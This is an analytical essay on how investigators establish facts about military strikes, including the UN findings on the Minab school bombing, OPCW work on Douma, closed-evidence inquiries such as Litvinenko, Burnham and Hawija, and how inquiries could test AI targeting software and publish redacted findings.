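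The mission put the death toll at 156 or more. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, but the people he listed add up to 155, which matches the state-media count, so either his list omits someone or his total is one too high. Press reports have presented a count of 157, including fifteen six-year-olds, as the mission's own. *United Nations says US may have committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, attributes that count to independent sources that the mission cited.

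The mission's most important factual finding was that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". Its investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base, including direct hits on the centre of the school. One missile hit the school's lower floor, and a short time later a second hit the upper floor, where staff had moved the children. The school stood about 72 metres from the base, and analysts usually estimate that a Tomahawk lands within about ten metres of its aim point. One missile aimed at the base might have strayed as far as the school, but two strays would be very unlikely to hit the middle of the same building. Most likely, someone had entered the building's own coordinates, which fits the leaked accounts of an outdated target record.

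Outside evidence answers some questions about the strike much better than others.

| Question | Evidence from outside the Pentagon | Strength of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose missiles hit the school? | Video, fragments and weapons analysis | Strong |
| Did the attackers aim at that building? | Two hits on its centre, and separate impacts on the base | Strong |
| Could they have seen that it was a school? | Satellite images of the wall, the separate entrance and the playground | Strong |
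| Did anyone who approved the strike suspect it? | Press leaks, and inference from how visible the school was | Weak |
| Did software propose the building? | Press leaks | Weak |

The mission could not determine even the exact time of the strike, only that it happened between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning. The launch records should show the time to the second.

The mission also investigated a strike that afternoon on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd, which killed 22 people. CENTCOM had denied in March that US forces struck the town that day. The mission found grounds to believe that the weapons were Precision Strike Missiles, a new American type that sprays tungsten pellets over a wide area. The physical evidence contradicted CENTCOM's denial, whereas at Minab it confirmed what Pentagon officials had already told reporters.

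### Aiming at a building is not the same as knowing what it is

The mission's finding about the point of impact rules out a stray missile, but it does not show that anyone meant to kill children, because a missile crew can aim at a school while believing that it is a barracks. Some coverage blurred this difference. In *UN Report*, for the website Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) wrote that the US "intentionally targeted a school building", which a reader could easily take to mean that the planners knew it was a school.

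For Minab, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The laws of war define an indiscriminate attack mainly as one that the attacker does not, or cannot, direct at a specific military target. The mission did not make the more serious charge that the US had intentionally directed the attack at a civilian object. In March it had made that finding about an Israeli strike in June 2025, according to a statement in Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026).

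To reach that finding, the mission first concluded that the US had not done "everything feasible" to verify that the building was a military target, although anyone could see that it was a school. It then concluded that this failure was "beyond mere negligence". AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, quotes the mission as writing that the US had struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

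Lawyers have found this reasoning weaker than the facts it rests on. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticizes the mission's analysis, although its author has no doubt that the US committed war crimes in this conflict. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), the law professor Gabor Rona found the mission's case against Iran convincing but thought the mission could have said more to support its case against the US.

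The legal label "indiscriminate" is awkward because people usually apply it to attacks that scatter over an area, and the mission described two missiles hitting the exact building they were meant to hit. The mission could answer that an attacker who doesn't check what a building is has not really directed the attack at a military target, however accurate the missile. That answer depends on how careless the attacker was, and it fails if staff made a reasonable check and were deceived.

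The charge therefore depends on what somebody knew, and the mission had the least evidence about that. Recklessness means knowing of a risk and taking it anyway, and only a person can do that. The mission attributed recklessness to "the US" and could not identify the officer who saw the risk. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a failure this obvious is evidence of a reckless state of mind. That argument is fair under a standard of reasonable grounds, but at a trial each defendant could reply that someone else was responsible for the failure.

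The press reported in July that a warning had been ignored. If true, this would be better evidence of recklessness than the visibility of the school, and one page of the Pentagon's investigation could confirm or refute it. The mission acknowledged in the finding itself that its evidence did not include American replies or a full public account of the Pentagon's inquiry.

### What the mission could say about AI

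AP, Reuters and Lotz (2026), in *UN report* for Axios, described the mission's findings as concerning the failure to verify the target, and none of their accounts mentioned AI. Anzalone quotes the mission as writing that civil-society organisations considered the most likely explanation to be reliance on outdated intelligence, among other failures of verification. The mission also cited New York Times and Reuters stories about the Pentagon's preliminary findings. The mission, a UN body with three legal experts, therefore depended largely on leaks already reported in the press for the central question of why the building was on the list.

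Reuters also reported that the mission said the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. AP and Axios did not mention this. It matters for questions about AI because a report that a commander had just arrived would probably reach planners through a different process from a years-old database entry. If both explanations have been offered, the evidence for deciding between them is in CENTCOM's files.

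None of the evidence the mission could gather itself would show how the target was chosen. A crater looks the same whether the target came from Maven, a sergeant or a ten-year-old list. Satellite images show what an analyst could have seen, but not which image the analyst was looking at. Interviews in Minab can establish how the children died, but nobody there knows how a target reached an operations room in another country. Only someone who had worked in that room could have told the mission, and such a witness would risk prison.

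The legal finding does not depend on whether a person or a machine proposed the building as a target, because the US had the same duty to check it either way. Like the German prosecutor's decision on the Kunduz tankers, the finding may be correct and still not help a military identify what to fix in its software.

### How a line about a drone in Libya spread

A UN body can also claim more about autonomy than its evidence supports. In March 2021 the Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors sanctions for the Security Council, published a final report of more than 500 pages. In one paragraph, the panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from around Tripoli in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target.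 The panel also wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

In late May, New Scientist reported that drones might have attacked people autonomously for the first time. Newspapers around the world covered the story, some with headlines about a killer robot that had hunted a human without orders. Many articles and speeches have since treated the episode as the first known killing by an autonomous weapon.

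The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody or had chosen a target without an operator. "Remotely engaged" suggests that a person was involved, and the word "or" leaves open which weapons struck the convoys. The sentence about programming describes what the drone could do, and the panel gave no evidence of which mode anyone had used. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not attack a person unless an operator pressed the button. He had a commercial reason to say so, as the company did when it earlier advertised the drone's autonomy.

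The panel could establish from wreckage that a Kargu-2 was there, and therefore that somebody had broken the arms embargo, which was the question it was appointed to answer. To learn whether a person had approved a particular attack, it would have needed the drone's memory, the record from the operator's tablet or the operator's testimony. It could have prevented most of the confusion by adding a sentence saying that it did not know whether the drones had operated autonomously. Readers tend to assume that a UN document applies the same standard of proof to every line, and the panel's aside about technology got much more attention than its findings about arms smuggling.

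### The chemical weapons inspectors

Unlike UN missions, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague works under a treaty that provides for handling secrets, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex on confidentiality. The OPCW grades information in three levels, its staff sign secrecy agreements, and a commission can hear disputes over breaches. A government can therefore give the inspectors intelligence or industrial data with some assurance about who will read it.

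For years, OPCW inspectors could report whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. A joint OPCW-UN body named perpetrators in Syria until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation attribute responsibility itself, and the OPCW then created the Investigation and Identification Team to do this.

The team's best-known case is Douma, near Damascus, where 43 people died on 7 April 2018. In January 2023 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on two apartment buildings. It based this finding on 66 witness statements, 70 environmental and medical samples, satellite images, models of how the gas spread and simulations of how the cylinders fell. Syria refused to deal with the team, but other governments shared information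 with it. The published report withholds names and details that could identify witnesses, so outsiders can follow the physical analysis but have to trust the team on some of the testimony.

That trust was already strained. An earlier OPCW mission had visited Douma two weeks after the attack and reported in March 2019 that chlorine had probably been used as a weapon. Two months later, somebody leaked an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who thought people had probably placed the cylinders by hand. A former inspector also complained that managers had kept doubts about the chemistry out of the published findings. Russia and Syria cited both men's claims as proof of a cover-up.

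The OPCW replied that three outside experts, using different methods, had supported its conclusion, and that Henderson's paper strayed into who was responsible, which that mission had no mandate to decide. It passed the paper to the new team. A 2020 inquiry found that both men had breached confidentiality, but it did not examine the science. For the 2023 report, investigators tested the theory that someone had staged the scene and asked the governments promoting it for evidence, but none supplied anything concrete. The report's case is much stronger than the leaked paper's, because the investigators had more data and explained the damage, the samples and the deaths together. But nearly four years had passed, and many people had stopped listening. The OPCW could have lost less trust by publishing the dissent, with its reasons for rejecting it, in the first report.

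Syria's position changed only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new authorities let OPCW teams visit sites and see documents that his government had hidden.

### A commission that needs permission

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission exists to investigate serious violations of the laws of war. Its fifteen members work under Article 90 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and more than seventy states have accepted its authority in advance. States that have not, including the United States, Iran and Israel, have to consent case by case. MSF asked the commission to investigate the American attack on its hospital in Kunduz. The commission offered its services, but neither the US nor Afghanistan agreed.

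The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission carried out its first investigation in 2017, 25 years after it began work. On 23 April, an armoured car carrying monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exploded on a road in separatist-held eastern Ukraine, killing Joseph Stone, an American paramedic, and injuring two colleagues. The OSCE asked the commission to lead a forensic inquiry, and the two signed an agreement setting its terms.

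By September the investigators had concluded that the car hit an anti-vehicle mine, probably of the Soviet-designed TM-62M type. They found that whoever laid the mine had not been targeting the monitors in particular, but had broken the laws of war by laying it on a road that civilians used. The OSCE published a summary. The inquiry had no mandate to determine who laid the mine, which helped make the inquiry acceptable in a place where each side would have blamed the other.

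The commission reached a clear finding in under five months, partly because it had consent and access to the wreck. It would be less useful to the public after an AI-involved incident, because Article 90 bars it from publishing its findings unless all parties to the conflict ask it to. A state could let it read targeting logs in confidence and then permanently block publication of the findings. Russia withdrew its acceptance of the commission's authority in 2019.

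### What states object to

Governments criticized in these reports usually call the investigators biased. Iran's *Clarification Note*, a reply to two of the mission's 2025 reports, called them "An Engineered Arrangement of Claims for Pre-Ordered Conclusions". The US stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council in February 2025, accusing it of bias against Israel. Both governments now face a report by the same three people, who accused Iran of crimes against humanity and the US of war crimes. Accusing both governments doesn't prove the report right, but it makes it very unlikely that the investigators were working for either one.

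The mission did give its critics something to use against it. Four days after the war began, it announced that the American and Israeli attacks and Iran's retaliation all violated the UN Charter, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. A defence lawyer would point out that the mission condemned the war before it had established how many people died in Minab. The mission could have investigated whether strikes were lawful without judging whether the war was.

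States also object that outsiders judge them without seeing their evidence. This does weaken any finding about intent, and the mission acknowledges this in its wording. But the US could have supplied the evidence and did not reply. A government may stay silent to protect sources or because it rejects the Council altogether, so its silence does not prove guilt. Still, it cannot fairly expect investigators to assume that the missing files would clear it.

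The complaint about selective mandates is the hardest to answer. The Council votes on which countries get a mission, so powerful states and their allies often escape one. The mission could examine Minab only because the Council was already investigating Iran for other reasons, and an identical strike in a country without a mission might have had no UN investigator. Selectivity distorts which cases the world hears about, but it does not alter physical evidence such as craters and missile fragments. The remedy would be more investigations, as the International Commission of Jurists (2026) implied when it told the Council that its credibility depended on addressing violations by all parties.

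A mandate can also be too narrow to cover both sides' conduct in an incident. In the legal analysis *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a retired British air force lawyer, asks any inquiry to examine why the school was so close to a military compound. Its location appears to breach Iran's duty to keep civilians away from military targets. The question is legitimate, and Iran holds the records needed to answer it, but the answer would not excuse an attacker who failed to notice the school.

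## How do public inquiries test evidence that must stay secret?

The UN mission could only ask Washington for its files on Minab. A judge leading a public inquiry under national law can usually order that country's ministers and officers to hand over documents and answer questions. But bereaved families, their lawyers and journalists may not see the secret evidence, so the inquiry has to find someone else to challenge it.

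### How a closed hearing works

British courts and inquiries use six main tools, and several other countries have similar ones.

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | The chair orders people to testify or produce documents, and disobeying is a crime | It stops at the border |
| Cleared counsel | The inquiry's own lawyers, with security clearance, read the files and question witnesses | They do not act for the victims |
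| Closed hearing | Only cleared people attend | Nobody outside can spot a false statement |
| Special advocate | A cleared barrister argues for someone who may not see the evidence | The advocate cannot discuss that evidence with the person |
| Gist | The excluded person receives an unclassified summary | It may be too vague to answer |
| Ruling on each secrecy claim | The judge weighs the harm from disclosure against the public interest, passage by passage | It is slow, and the judge depends on officials' predictions of harm |

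In the earlier example, targeting software chose a family's house because of an intercepted call on a phone they no longer owned. The special advocate can read the intercept but doesn't know that the family's son sold the phone, and the family doesn't know that the sale matters. Once she has read the intercept, the advocate needs permission to ask them about it. If the family received a gist saying that the software had linked the house to a fighter through a phone, they could easily explain the mistake. If officials persuaded the judge that the word "phone" revealed too much, the family might learn only that "intelligence" had linked the house to a fighter, and could do little more than deny it.

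Parliament introduced special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised Britain's use of secret evidence in deportation cases. Public inquiries usually rely on their own counsel instead, on the theory that an inquiry has no opposing sides.

### Litvinenko: a coroner who could not use what he had read

Alexander Litvinenko, a Kremlin critic and former Russian security officer, died in London in November 2006 after drinking tea laced with radioactive polonium. Sir Robert Owen, a High Court judge, took over the inquest in August 2012. According to the High Court's judgment in *Litvinenko, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State*, Owen and his counsel had access to files from many government departments and agencies, but the government could still claim immunity from disclosing them.

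A coroner who accepts such a claim must exclude the document, because an inquest cannot consider it in private. Owen would have had to reach his conclusions while ignoring secret material about Russia's possible role. He asked for a public inquiry, which could hear that material in closed session. The home secretary refused, but Litvinenko's widow, Marina, won a court challenge, and the inquiry opened in July 2014. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Litvinenko* (2016) attributes the inquiry's creation largely to Owen's insistence.

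In the Litvinenko Inquiry, Owen held 34 days of open hearings and put the transcripts and documents online, according to his statement in IBTimes UK's *Alexander Litvinenko inquiry opens*. He heard other witnesses in closed session. The published report has an appendix on the orders that restricted evidence and lists the closed appendices, so readers at least know that some material was withheld.

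The report came out on 21 January 2016. Owen was sure that two Russians, Andrei Lugovoi and Dmitri Kovtun, had poisoned Litvinenko. He also found that President Putin had "probably approved" the operation, "taking full account of all the evidence and analysis available" to him, as quoted in BBC News' *Litvinenko inquiry*. Because that included the closed evidence, readers can check the finding about Lugovoi and Kovtun much better than the one about Putin. Britain imposed new sanctions the same day, according to European Sanctions' *New UK sanctions for Litvinenko killing* (2016).

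Russia's foreign ministry called the inquiry "politicised", and a correspondent for the state broadcaster Russia Today said it lacked hard evidence, according to BBC News (2016). The complaint about evidence is reasonable for Putin's approval, which outsiders cannot test, but not for the poisoning, because investigators used public evidence to trace the polonium across London. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the killing, without having seen Britain's secret files. It drew its own conclusions from Russia's refusal to hand over documents.

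### Operation Burnham: the report in the safe

In August 2010 New Zealand's special forces led a night raid, called Operation Burnham, on villages in Baghlan province, Afghanistan. The Defence Force dismissed claims that civilians had died. The journalists Nicky Hager and Jon Stephenson alleged in a 2017 book that the raid had killed six civilians. In 2018 the government appointed Sir Terence Arnold, a retired Supreme Court judge, and Sir Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister, to investigate.

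The inquiry could compel evidence and read classified files, and it heard most of the secret military evidence behind closed doors. The Afghan villagers lost confidence in it and withdrew in 2019. But the inquiry also held public hearings about a coalition assessment that found a faulty helicopter gunsight might have led to civilian casualties. A copy had been in a Defence Force safe since 2011, while ministers and the public continued to hear that the allegations were unfounded. Officers had to explain this at the public hearings, in front of journalists.

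Arnold and Palmer reported in July 2020 that the raid had been lawful, that a child had died, and that the Defence Force had repeatedly given ministers and the public wrong information. They found no organised cover-up. Their first recommendation led to an expert review of the Defence Force, which the Cabinet considered in November 2021, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *Report of the Expert Review Group* (2021). Parliament acted on another recommendation in 2023 by creating an Inspector-General of Defence, who is independent of the Defence Force, so future complainants will be able to have an outsider look at the files without first attracting wide publicity.

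### Britain's Afghanistan inquiry: secrets within secrets

In December 2022, after lawsuits by Afghan families and reporting by the BBC, the defence secretary set up an inquiry into whether British special forces had unlawfully killed people during night raids between mid-2010 and mid-2013. The Ministry of Defence's *Independent inquiry into alleged unlawful activity by British armed forces* named Lord Justice Haddon-Cave as the inquiry's chair. He is also examining whether military police investigated the killings properly.

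The chair of the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan has used his powers against senior people. In 2024 he ordered Johnny Mercer, then a serving minister, to identify officers who had told Mercer about the allegations. Special forces witnesses mostly testify in closed hearings, and the inquiry publishes summaries when it can, according to its *Financial Report* (2025).

Some evidence is withheld even from people allowed into the closed hearings. In June 2025, according to his *Ruling on the approach in principle to Restricted closed hearings*, the chair approved "Green" hearings, which are open only to a small group and exclude the legal team that the defence ministry provides for military witnesses. Unusually for a dispute over unseen evidence, the objection came from the military's side, when a witness known as IIA126 went to court over his exclusion. The parties in the High Court's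 *Witness IIA126 -v- Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2025) include the defence secretary, the Afghan families and whoever asked for the Green restrictions. In 2026 a judge refused to order wider disclosure ahead of the main hearing, according to Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*.

The inquiry has already published more than the four-year military police investigation did. An expert report it commissioned found that investigation "poorly led" and "inadequately resourced" (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation*). Prospect's *A failed military police investigation?* (2026) praised the inquiry for releasing documents that the public would normally never see. *Fresh testimonies emerge in UK forces' Afghanistan war crimes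 inquiry* (Sarwari, July 2026) reported a former army reservist's testimony that British forces had killed three brothers in 2012 despite information that they were farmers. The chair has not yet made final findings, and until he does, the government has little to change and prosecutors have little to act on.

### Can anyone trust evidence that no opponent has seen?

Lord Kerr, a judge of Britain's Supreme Court, objected in 2011 that "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead." A judge who sees everything may feel well informed while relying on a mistake that the person excluded from the hearing could have exposed.

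Special advocates have been among the sharpest critics of closed procedures. In 2011 most of them told the government in a joint response that these procedures were "inherently unfair". They complained that they could not question their clients after reading the secret material, that the government disclosed it late, and that they had no realistic way to call evidence. Finding errors in secret evidence can depend on luck. In 2006 the government's secret evidence linked the same false passport to two different men in separate cases, and the contradiction came to light because the same special advocate happened to be working on both.

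In 2004 a special British tribunal freed a Libyan detainee, known as M, after his special advocates challenged the secret case against him. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision and praised the procedure. In 2009 the House of Lords, following the European Court of Human Rights, accepted that special advocates were not enough on their own. A person under severe restrictions must also be told enough of the case against them to give the advocates useful instructions. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let judges use closed procedures in ordinary civil claims unless Parliament authorised it, which Parliament did in 2013. The government's main argument for the law was that a court that cannot hear secret evidence may be unable to decide a case at all. American judges dismissed Khaled el-Masri's lawsuit against the CIA for this reason.

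The law required a review of its first five years, which ended in June 2018, but the review did not begin until February 2021. Sir Duncan Ouseley, who had once presided over the tribunal that hears secret deportation cases, finished it that December, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*. The government published it in November 2022.

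A more recent case supports Lord Kerr's view. The security service MI5 told judges that it had never confirmed or denied whether a violent man, known as Agent X, worked for it. A BBC journalist could prove that an MI5 officer had told him that Agent X did. Judges and special advocates who could see secret files had not discovered the falsehood. In 2026 IPCO completed an investigation into how two courts came to receive false evidence. It gave the courts and ministers a closed report, and an open version went to Parliament, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026).

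As the objection says, a judge's access to secret evidence does not make that evidence reliable, but closed findings can still have value. A finding deserves more confidence if somebody with a duty to the excluded side has challenged it, and if public evidence supports it. Public evidence supports Owen's findings, but Marina Litvinenko's lawyers could not attend the closed hearings. Openness also affects whether people accept a result. The Justice Gap, criticising secret testimony in an inquiry into undercover policing, argued that people resist decisions when they suspect that somebody is deceiving them, and the Afghan villagers left the Burnham inquiry long before it had decided anything.

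### Hawija: what the ally would not share

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives stored there blew up, killing at least 70 civilians. A redacted American summary, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), reported 136 destroyed buildings. The Dutch public did not learn until 2019 that its air force was responsible.

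After a unanimous vote in parliament, the Dutch cabinet appointed a commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. It had weaker powers than the three other inquiries, because interviews were voluntary and it could request documents but not demand them. Its members needed security vetting and a secure office before they could read state secrets. They held 31 formal interviews with Dutch officials, politicians and officers, and visited Hawija in 2023. To protect the witnesses, they agreed to destroy the recordings and transcripts after publication.

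The Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025) needed more than a year to arrange a conversation with the Americans. CENTCOM cancelled a planned visit at the last moment and offered a video call, in which its experts gave no specific answer about how long analysts had to watch a target before a strike. The commission also reported that, before the Hawija strike, the CIA had confirmed that the site was a bomb factory but noted a risk to the neighbourhood next to it. This passage was blacked out in the copy of the American investigation that the Dutch ministry received in 2016, because the Netherlands does not belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The ministry first read it in a version released under the American freedom of information law.

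The Intercept (2022) quoted emails by an American targeting specialist that were also released under that law. His team had spent hours "working and reworking" the target so that the estimate of civilian damage would permit a strike, and he pointed out that the method did not account for secondary explosions. The Dutch commission wrote that nothing in the American investigations suggested that the planners had doubts. The emails make that harder to accept, although the specialist also insisted that the estimate was accurate.

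Dutch officers could not check such estimates. The commission's addendum (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026) cites an October 2014 message from a Dutch officer at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, who wrote that he had to trust the damage calculations because he was not allowed to see them. The commission did not think the Americans had deliberately kept the CIA's remark from the Dutch. It blamed the Netherlands for sending neither an intelligence officer nor a lawyer to the centre, whereas Denmark had sent both.

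The worst obstruction came from the commission's own government. The commission had repeatedly asked for video that a Dutch F-16 shot the next morning. Until November 2022, the ministry's list marked the video as present and classified. Officials then said it had been overwritten. Two months after the report came out in January 2025, the ministry announced that it had found the video. The commission reopened its inquiry and saw that the blast had wrecked part of a residential area as well as the industrial zone. It concluded that officials and soldiers had obstructed its search for the truth, but it did not change its main finding, that intelligence services had missed the quantity of explosives. Only a power to compel evidence, backed by penalties, would have given those officials a strong reason to look harder.

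Within months of the strike, British and American planners had begun to allow for secondary explosions. The Dutch changes came more slowly, and the addendum still recommends better archives and an assessment of whether Dutch military intelligence can now judge an ally's targets. Parliament debated the addendum more than eleven years after the bombing, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*.

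### When the ally owns the data and the software

If the target at Hawija had come from an American AI system, and the Dutch officer had received a map reference, a score and a damage estimate, a Dutch judge with full powers would still face these limits.

| What the inquiry needs | Who holds it | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|
| The score and the Dutch approval | The Dutch ministry | Order the ministry to hand them over |
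| The intelligence behind the score | American agencies | Ask |
| The model, its settings and its logs | The US military and its supplier | Ask both |
| Permission to publish a gist | The US, as originator | Overrule it where national law allows, and risk a quarrel |

Without the intelligence, the inquiry cannot check whether the facts were right, and without the software as well, it cannot find out whether the machine misread correct facts. Each country can then give a true answer that does not explain what went wrong. The Netherlands can say it relied in good faith on an ally's target, and the United States can say a Dutch officer approved the strike. *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), a Dutch investigation of another strike, describes a similar case that did not involve AI. It found that the target was legitimate on the information available at the time, that this information came from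 coalition partners, and that the building was a home.

Judges can sometimes order the release of an ally's intelligence against its wishes. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal made the government publish seven paragraphs about what the CIA had told British intelligence of its treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident who had been held at Guantánamo Bay. The government had warned that the United States might share less intelligence as a result. The court ordered publication partly because an American judge had already described the treatment in public. In 2013 Parliament responded by stopping courts from ordering the disclosure of intelligence in similar cases. Courts can also release only what their own government holds, which is little if an ally shared only a score from its AI system.

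It is much easier to get an ally's consent to share secret records before a war than after a disaster. A country that joins a coalition could refuse to act on AI recommendations unless the supplier state agrees to preserve the records and let a few cleared investigators examine them. The ally could still break that promise, and small states may feel unable to insist on it. The Dutch could already refuse individual strikes, so they had some bargaining power. If the ally refuses access, the inquiry should publish that fact and list the questions it could not answer as a result.

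### What an AI case would add

Judges and barristers cannot tell from a log file whether software has misread a record. Britain's Inquiries Act lets a chair appoint expert assessors, and an AI inquiry would need at least one with security clearance and experience testing AI models. The closest parallel is the forensic programme in the Afghanistan inquiry, where specialists in ballistics, wounds and blood patterns check photographs of the dead against the military's accounts. The programme uses methods designed to limit confirmation bias, according to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Inquiry update newsletter March 2026* (2026).

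The assessor would run the replay test, and the judge would hold a closed hearing on the results. Software is easier to test this way than an informant, because a special advocate's own expert can rerun a model many times with small changes, while nobody can safely bring an informant back to repeat his story twenty times. Suppose the software nominates the family's house in 180 of 200 runs. The advocate asks the assessor to remove the phone record, and the software then nominates the house in only 9. She has shown that the choice depended almost entirely on that record, without needing to know how the model works.

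The judge could then tell the family, in a gist, that the software had linked their house to a fighter mainly through one old piece of information about a phone. This would not reveal the model's settings or how the ally intercepted the call. The family could reply that their son had sold the phone, and the judge could ask the agency whether it had known. The family's lawyers should also be able to propose changes for the assessor to test, because they may know of a school sign or a market day that no one with security clearance would think of.

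A replay cannot establish whether the intercept was genuine, so that part of the evidence would still need to be tested by questioning. Staffing may be a harder problem, because most engineers with both the clearance and the experience have probably worked for the military or its suppliers. A judge who cannot follow the mathematics may also simply believe the more confident expert. The judge would have fewer disputes to decide if the two experts had to agree on the test in advance, run it together and write down exactly where they differ.

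## How can findings be published without exposing sources?

Anyone reporting on an AI-involved incident has to assume that enemy analysts will read the report as closely as the victims' families do. A public report needs more detail than the gist a judge gives to one family, because it has to convince strangers. To publish that detail safely, the writer needs to know which facts explain the harm and which would reveal how the state gathers intelligence.

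### What the public needs and what needs protection

The two kinds of fact overlap less than officials often suggest.

| What the public needs | What usually needs protection |
|---|---|
| What the weapon hit, and whom it harmed | Which sensor watched the place, and how much it could see |
| Why staff thought the attack was lawful | Who informed them, or whose calls they intercepted |
| What the AI proposed, and from what kind of information | The score at which a building reaches the list |
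| Which officers checked the proposal, by role, and for how long | Names of informants, analysts and crews |
| What failed | The exact conditions that make it fail again |
| What will change | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |

Suppose that investigators have written this paragraph in a secret report on an invented airstrike.

> At 04.12 on 9 May, the targeting software ranked a house in Tal Harun ninth of 212 candidates. The ranking relied on a call that an allied service had intercepted from a phone registered to a militia quartermaster, who had sold the phone in January. On 2 May FALCON, a guard at the grain market, told his handler that a family had moved into the house. An analyst entered this as unconfirmed, and the software showed it only on a second screen. Drone video did not help, because children and goats look the same on the infrared camera above 6,000 metres. Major R. approved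 the strike after 70 seconds without opening the second screen. The missile killed four civilians.

The public version could read as follows.

> On 9 May the air force destroyed a house in Tal Harun and killed four civilians. Staff believed, from out-of-date information, that a militia was using the house. The same information led the targeting software to rank the house ninth on its list. The air force already had a report that a family might live there, but the software showed it only on a second screen. The officer who approved the strike took 70 seconds and did not open that screen. The software now shows such reports first. This version omits the origin of the out-of-date information and of the report, and one passage about a camera.

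Removing the guard's code name and job would not protect him if the date stayed in. A militia that learned of a tip on 2 May could ask who had walked past the house that week. The published version omits the phone because the ally has not consented to its mention. It also omits the total of 212, because an enemy who collected such totals from many reports could estimate how many targets the air force handles in a day.

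The public version keeps the 70-second figure. An official might prefer "after a review", but publishing the number endangers nobody, and it is the most embarrassing fact in the paragraph. The phrase "out-of-date information" still leaves the family unable to tell whether the air force or its ally made the mistake.

### Redactions and twin versions

The simplest way to publish a secret report is to black out passages and print a reason beside each gap. Visible gaps also help readers request what was withheld. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010), a post about the legal scholar David Pozen's work, explains that people can request a document much more easily when they know something about it than when they don't know it exists. A list of closed appendices, like the one in the Litvinenko report, helps in the same way.

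But the reasons given for withholding information are often too broad to test. "Intelligence sources and methods" could refer to a satellite or to a neighbour who gave information. Redaction can also fail. In March 2005 American soldiers at a Baghdad checkpoint killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who was bringing a freed hostage to the airport. The US military published its investigation with the classified passages blacked out, but readers recovered soldiers' names and details of how checkpoints worked by copying the text into another program.

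Investigators can write the secret and public versions together, so that each secret paragraph has a public counterpart or a marked gap. Classifying each paragraph separately, as the inspector general did in the report on Hegseth's Signal messages, makes this easier. The two versions may still reach different conclusions. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and a public paper based on it. The Senate intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public paper had dropped many of the caveats, including phrases such as "we judge", and so presented the agencies' opinions as facts. Someone who has read both versions should therefore certify that the public one is neither more nor less certain than the secret one.

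### Statements of confidence

Investigators can also state how sure they are of a finding without identifying their sources. American intelligence analysts use fixed terms for probability. For example, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Separately, they rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence. An investigator could write that the approving officer very likely saw a warning, with moderate confidence because one log is missing. This is more informative than "the officer may have seen a warning".

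Readers still cannot check whether a stated confidence level is justified. In January 2017 the CIA and FBI publicly expressed high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the National Security Agency expressed only moderate confidence. The public version left out most of the evidence, so outsiders could not tell which confidence level was right. A CIA review in 2025 concluded that the judgement had not merited high confidence. Trump's own appointee was running the CIA by then, and readers could not fully check the review either.

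### How Dutch prosecutors used American intelligence on MH17

A stronger technique is to let an outsider with security clearance read the secret evidence and vouch for the public summary. The Dutch criminal case over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 is a far-reaching example.

The United States has secret military systems for detecting missile launches. An American intelligence official gave Dutch investigators a written statement about the launch these systems detected when MH17 dropped out of contact. According to the statement, quoted in the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, an SA-11 (NATO's name for a Buk missile) was launched about six kilometres south of Snizhne. The statement gave the weapon, place and approximate time without including images or describing how the detection system worked.

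Dutch law lets a designated prosecutor inspect the secret files behind a report from the country's own intelligence services. The Americans made an exception and let the Dutch national prosecutor for counterterrorism and intelligence do something similar. In the United States, officials briefed him and showed him classified documents, though not all the underlying data. He concluded that the sources he had seen supported the statement.

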